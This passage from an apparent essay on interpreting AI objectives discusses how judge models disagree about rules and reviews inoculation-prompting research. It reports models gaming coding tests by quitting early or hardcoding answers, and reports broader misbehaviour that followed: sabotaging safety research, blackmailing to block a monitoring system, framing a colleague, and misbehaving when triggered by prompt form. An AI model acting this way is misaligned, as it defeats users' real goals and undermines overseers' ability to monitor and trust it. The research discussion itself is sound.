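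An average can also hide new disagreements. On the rule about humanity's benefit, every strategy lowered average entropy. Yet with all but one strategy, entropy rose more per conversation where the judges had previously agreed than it fell per conversation where they had disagreed. The overall average still fell because the judges had previously agreed on so few conversations.

Leaving the strategy out can affect the judgment. Where narrow and broad readings led to opposite judgments, all five models tended to follow the broad one when they had no instructions, though this varied from rule to rule. An author who names no community therefore leaves the choice to the default tendencies of whichever model does the judging.

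### Rewriting the rule

A second remedy is to change the rule itself. He and colleagues had a small model propose new wordings for five rules. They measured disagreement differently this time, by having one judge model apply each of the twelve strategies in turn. In one version, they trained the small model with a reward mostly for consistency and partly for staying close to the original text. The best revisions reduced entropy from between 0.27 and 0.41 to between 0.02 and 0.10.

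These figures can't be compared directly with those in the table, because they show how much one model's judgments vary with its instructions, while the table shows how much five models differ. The rules were also different.

One of the rules originally required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The revision requires only that it "not promote or condone" them, and entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. The new version is much easier to apply to a response unrelated to these subjects, such as a soup recipe, but it is weaker. A response that described torture without comment might satisfy it and fail the original. Seven people rated how well revisions kept the original meaning, on a scale from −1 (a significant change) to 1 (little or no change), and this one averaged 0.43.

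Another method, prompting a model with difficult examples, failed badly on the rule about minimising long-term risks to humanity. Its revision required every response to include at least one original song or rhyme promoting safety. Judges would agree fairly easily on whether a response contains a song, but the annotators gave the revision an average score of −0.86. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistency does not guarantee a match with what the rule's maker intended. Kripke's Wittgenstein would add that the members of a panel may agree perfectly only because they all make the same mistake.

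The interpreters in this study were prompted models, not human communities. The five models came from three families and may share habits that physicians or tenants do not, and the researchers chose the twelve strategies without a systematic method. No one told the judges to read a rule as nurses or lawyers would and then checked their answers against those of real nurses or lawyers. That experiment would better test whether a specification can name its community. The results so far give some reason to expect that naming a community would reduce disagreement, but not that it would lead judges to that community's actual reading.

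### Telling a model that an exploit is allowed

Developers can also declare a convention to the system they are training. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported training models by reinforcement learning on coding tasks whose tests the models could exploit. The models learned the exploits and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as sabotaging safety research. When an instruction during training described the exploits as acceptable, the models still used them, but the wider misbehaviour did not follow. Researchers call this method inoculation prompting.

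In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta. They changed the tests for 103 coding problems so that the expected answers were wrong. The model could pass by, for example, quitting before the tests ran or writing the expected answers into its program, and its instructions hinted at these exploits. In some runs, they added a statement that the model's only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking "is considered aligned behavior in this case".

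They then tested the trained models for other kinds of misbehaviour. In one scenario, the model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system to monitor it. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules to gain a larger role in the firm's trading. Compared with models that had never learned to exploit the tests, models that had learned to do so without permission misbehaved more, and models that had learned with permission scored about the same.

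Under the two-index definition, the permission changes whether the exploits are gaming. If the trainers' declared reading governs, a program that quits early does what they asked, because they said passing the tests was the only goal. After the same kind of act, systems behaved differently elsewhere depending on whether the trainers had declared it acceptable. This is the best evidence that a declaration can affect what a system learns as well as how people judge it.

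It is not evidence that the model adopted the trainers' convention. Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the same view in advance by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably and approved more of its own exploits, even under adversarial questioning. But after it learned to exploit the tests, it misbehaved more than models that had received neither the documents nor permission. All four runs with documents scored higher for misbehaviour than any of the five runs without them. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association but do not easily override an existing one, such as a link between reward hacking and bad conduct.

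A model can therefore state a convention and argue for it without generalising from its training in the way the convention implies. In this experiment, the declaration worked when it was in the task instructions and failed when it was in background reading, though the researchers tested only one model on one set of problems.

The permission may also affect a model's behaviour after training. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained models on examples of bad behaviour, such as insecure code and obvious lies, with an instruction that made the behaviour acceptable. The models behaved well on standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt had a similar form to the training instruction, even if it had the opposite meaning. A person who had understood the permission would not take its opposite as permission too, so these models seem to have responded partly to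 the form of the words. The effect was weaker, but did not disappear, when the models trained on their own outputs or on examples with written reasoning, which is closer to how Anthropic has used the method.

According to Jose and Stastny, another replication, by Golechha and colleagues in 2026, found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting on the models it tested, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The permission may prevent wider misbehaviour, but only by giving up on the original objective. A user who wanted working software still gets a program that quits before the tests run.

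### Who reads the declaration?

One philosophical objection is that a clause naming a community must itself be interpreted, even by a system that tries to follow the declared convention. For example, "Read this as tournament players would" is ambiguous because some correspondence tournaments, in which players have days to choose a move, allow help from a chess engine. A model that took its moves from another engine might therefore satisfy the clause. The author could add that she meant tournaments played face to face, but that clause would need interpretation too, as would any clause added after it.

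Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues for a similar conclusion about the principles developers use to train AI systems. General principles can conflict or leave a case open, and adding more doesn't solve this, because someone must still judge which one matters in each case. The C standard is a practical example, since programmers have argued about its definition of undefined behaviour.

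The regress shows that no declaration is complete, but the best reply is that an incomplete declaration is still useful if it settles the cases that arise. Leiba's clarification answered a doubt that readers actually had, and they are unlikely to need another document to define a capital letter. The doubt about correspondence chess doesn't affect how we judge a model that altered the stored position, because players in both kinds of tournament would reject the alteration.

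This reply works better for internet standards than for AI objectives. Engineers who build equipment to a standard mostly want it to work with other people's equipment, so they have little reason to look for a reading that would make it incompatible. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, including behaviour that exploits a gap nobody noticed, so a disproportionate number of the cases that arise will be ones the declaration failed to settle.

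Naming a community has an advantage over listing definitions, because people can ask its members about cases the specification's author didn't foresee. The specification can even name the people who will decide, such as three tournament arbiters voting by majority. Their decision ends the regress in practice, because nobody has to interpret the word "tournament" any further. But the system can't know that decision when it acts, and three arbiters may not represent players in general.

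The objection also leaves out a more ordinary problem. Whoever writes a declaration can choose a community that suits them. A company could declare that its benchmark follows the conventions of security contests and then count every break-in as a success. Readers of the declaration would at least know this before they saw the scores. People who never see the declaration, such as tenants reading a landlord's advertisement for "spacious" flats, get no such warning.

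### Asking first

Few users who ask for a quiet hotel will specify which linguistic community fixes the meaning of "quiet". Razeghi observes that when a request is unclear, a system can ask a question, give a tentative answer, offer a restricted alternative or refuse. If it asks, the answer comes in time to guide it. If the robot in the Lego task could have asked whether turning the block over would count, the designer would have had to decide before the robot acted instead of afterwards.

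An agent can't usefully ask about every doubt, so it needs a way to tell which ones matter. Vaithilingam and colleagues suggest that a conflict in a user's list of rules could prompt a request for clarification. The entropy measure might serve the same purpose, although He and colleagues do not propose this. The agent could judge its planned action under twelve interpretive strategies and consult the user if the judgments differed too much. He and colleagues, for their own purposes, treated an entropy of 0.9 or more as high, which for twelve judgments means that at least four must differ from the rest. That threshold would be far too lax for an agent about to overwrite a user's files, since the agent could go ahead even if the action was forbidden under three of the twelve strategies. The threshold should depend on how much harm a mistake would do.

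An agent that works overnight may also have nobody to ask. It could then act on the meaning it has reason to know the user holds, or wait if the action can't be undone. And asking doesn't help when the problem isn't a misunderstanding. For example, o3 could already tell METR that its exploit went against the user's intention, so it would have learned nothing new from asking a clarifying question.

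Evaluators may also miss whether a model asks for clarification. Many tests present fixed responses and check which one the model prefers. Razeghi points out that such tests can't measure how often the model would ask if it wrote its own response.

### Naming the community in the verdict

An evaluator who did not declare a community beforehand can still name one in her report. She might write that the model gamed the task as tournament players read it but completed it as security contestants read it. She can say this without asking the user, and anyone who knows the two communities can check it. If every admissible community agrees, she can leave the qualification out, as under supervaluation. Razeghi similarly recommends that AI systems or their trainers record why they put one principle ahead of another, much as a judge does, so that outsiders can review the decision.

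A report of this kind comes too late for a user whose files are already blank. It suits benchmarks, where the main risk is that readers will misunderstand a score. Asking suits an agent that is about to do something damaging to one person. Neither is much use during reinforcement learning, because a system may make thousands of attempts with nobody to ask, and each attempt must receive a single reward instead of a list of verdicts. The developer has to choose a reading before training begins, and she can publish it with the results.
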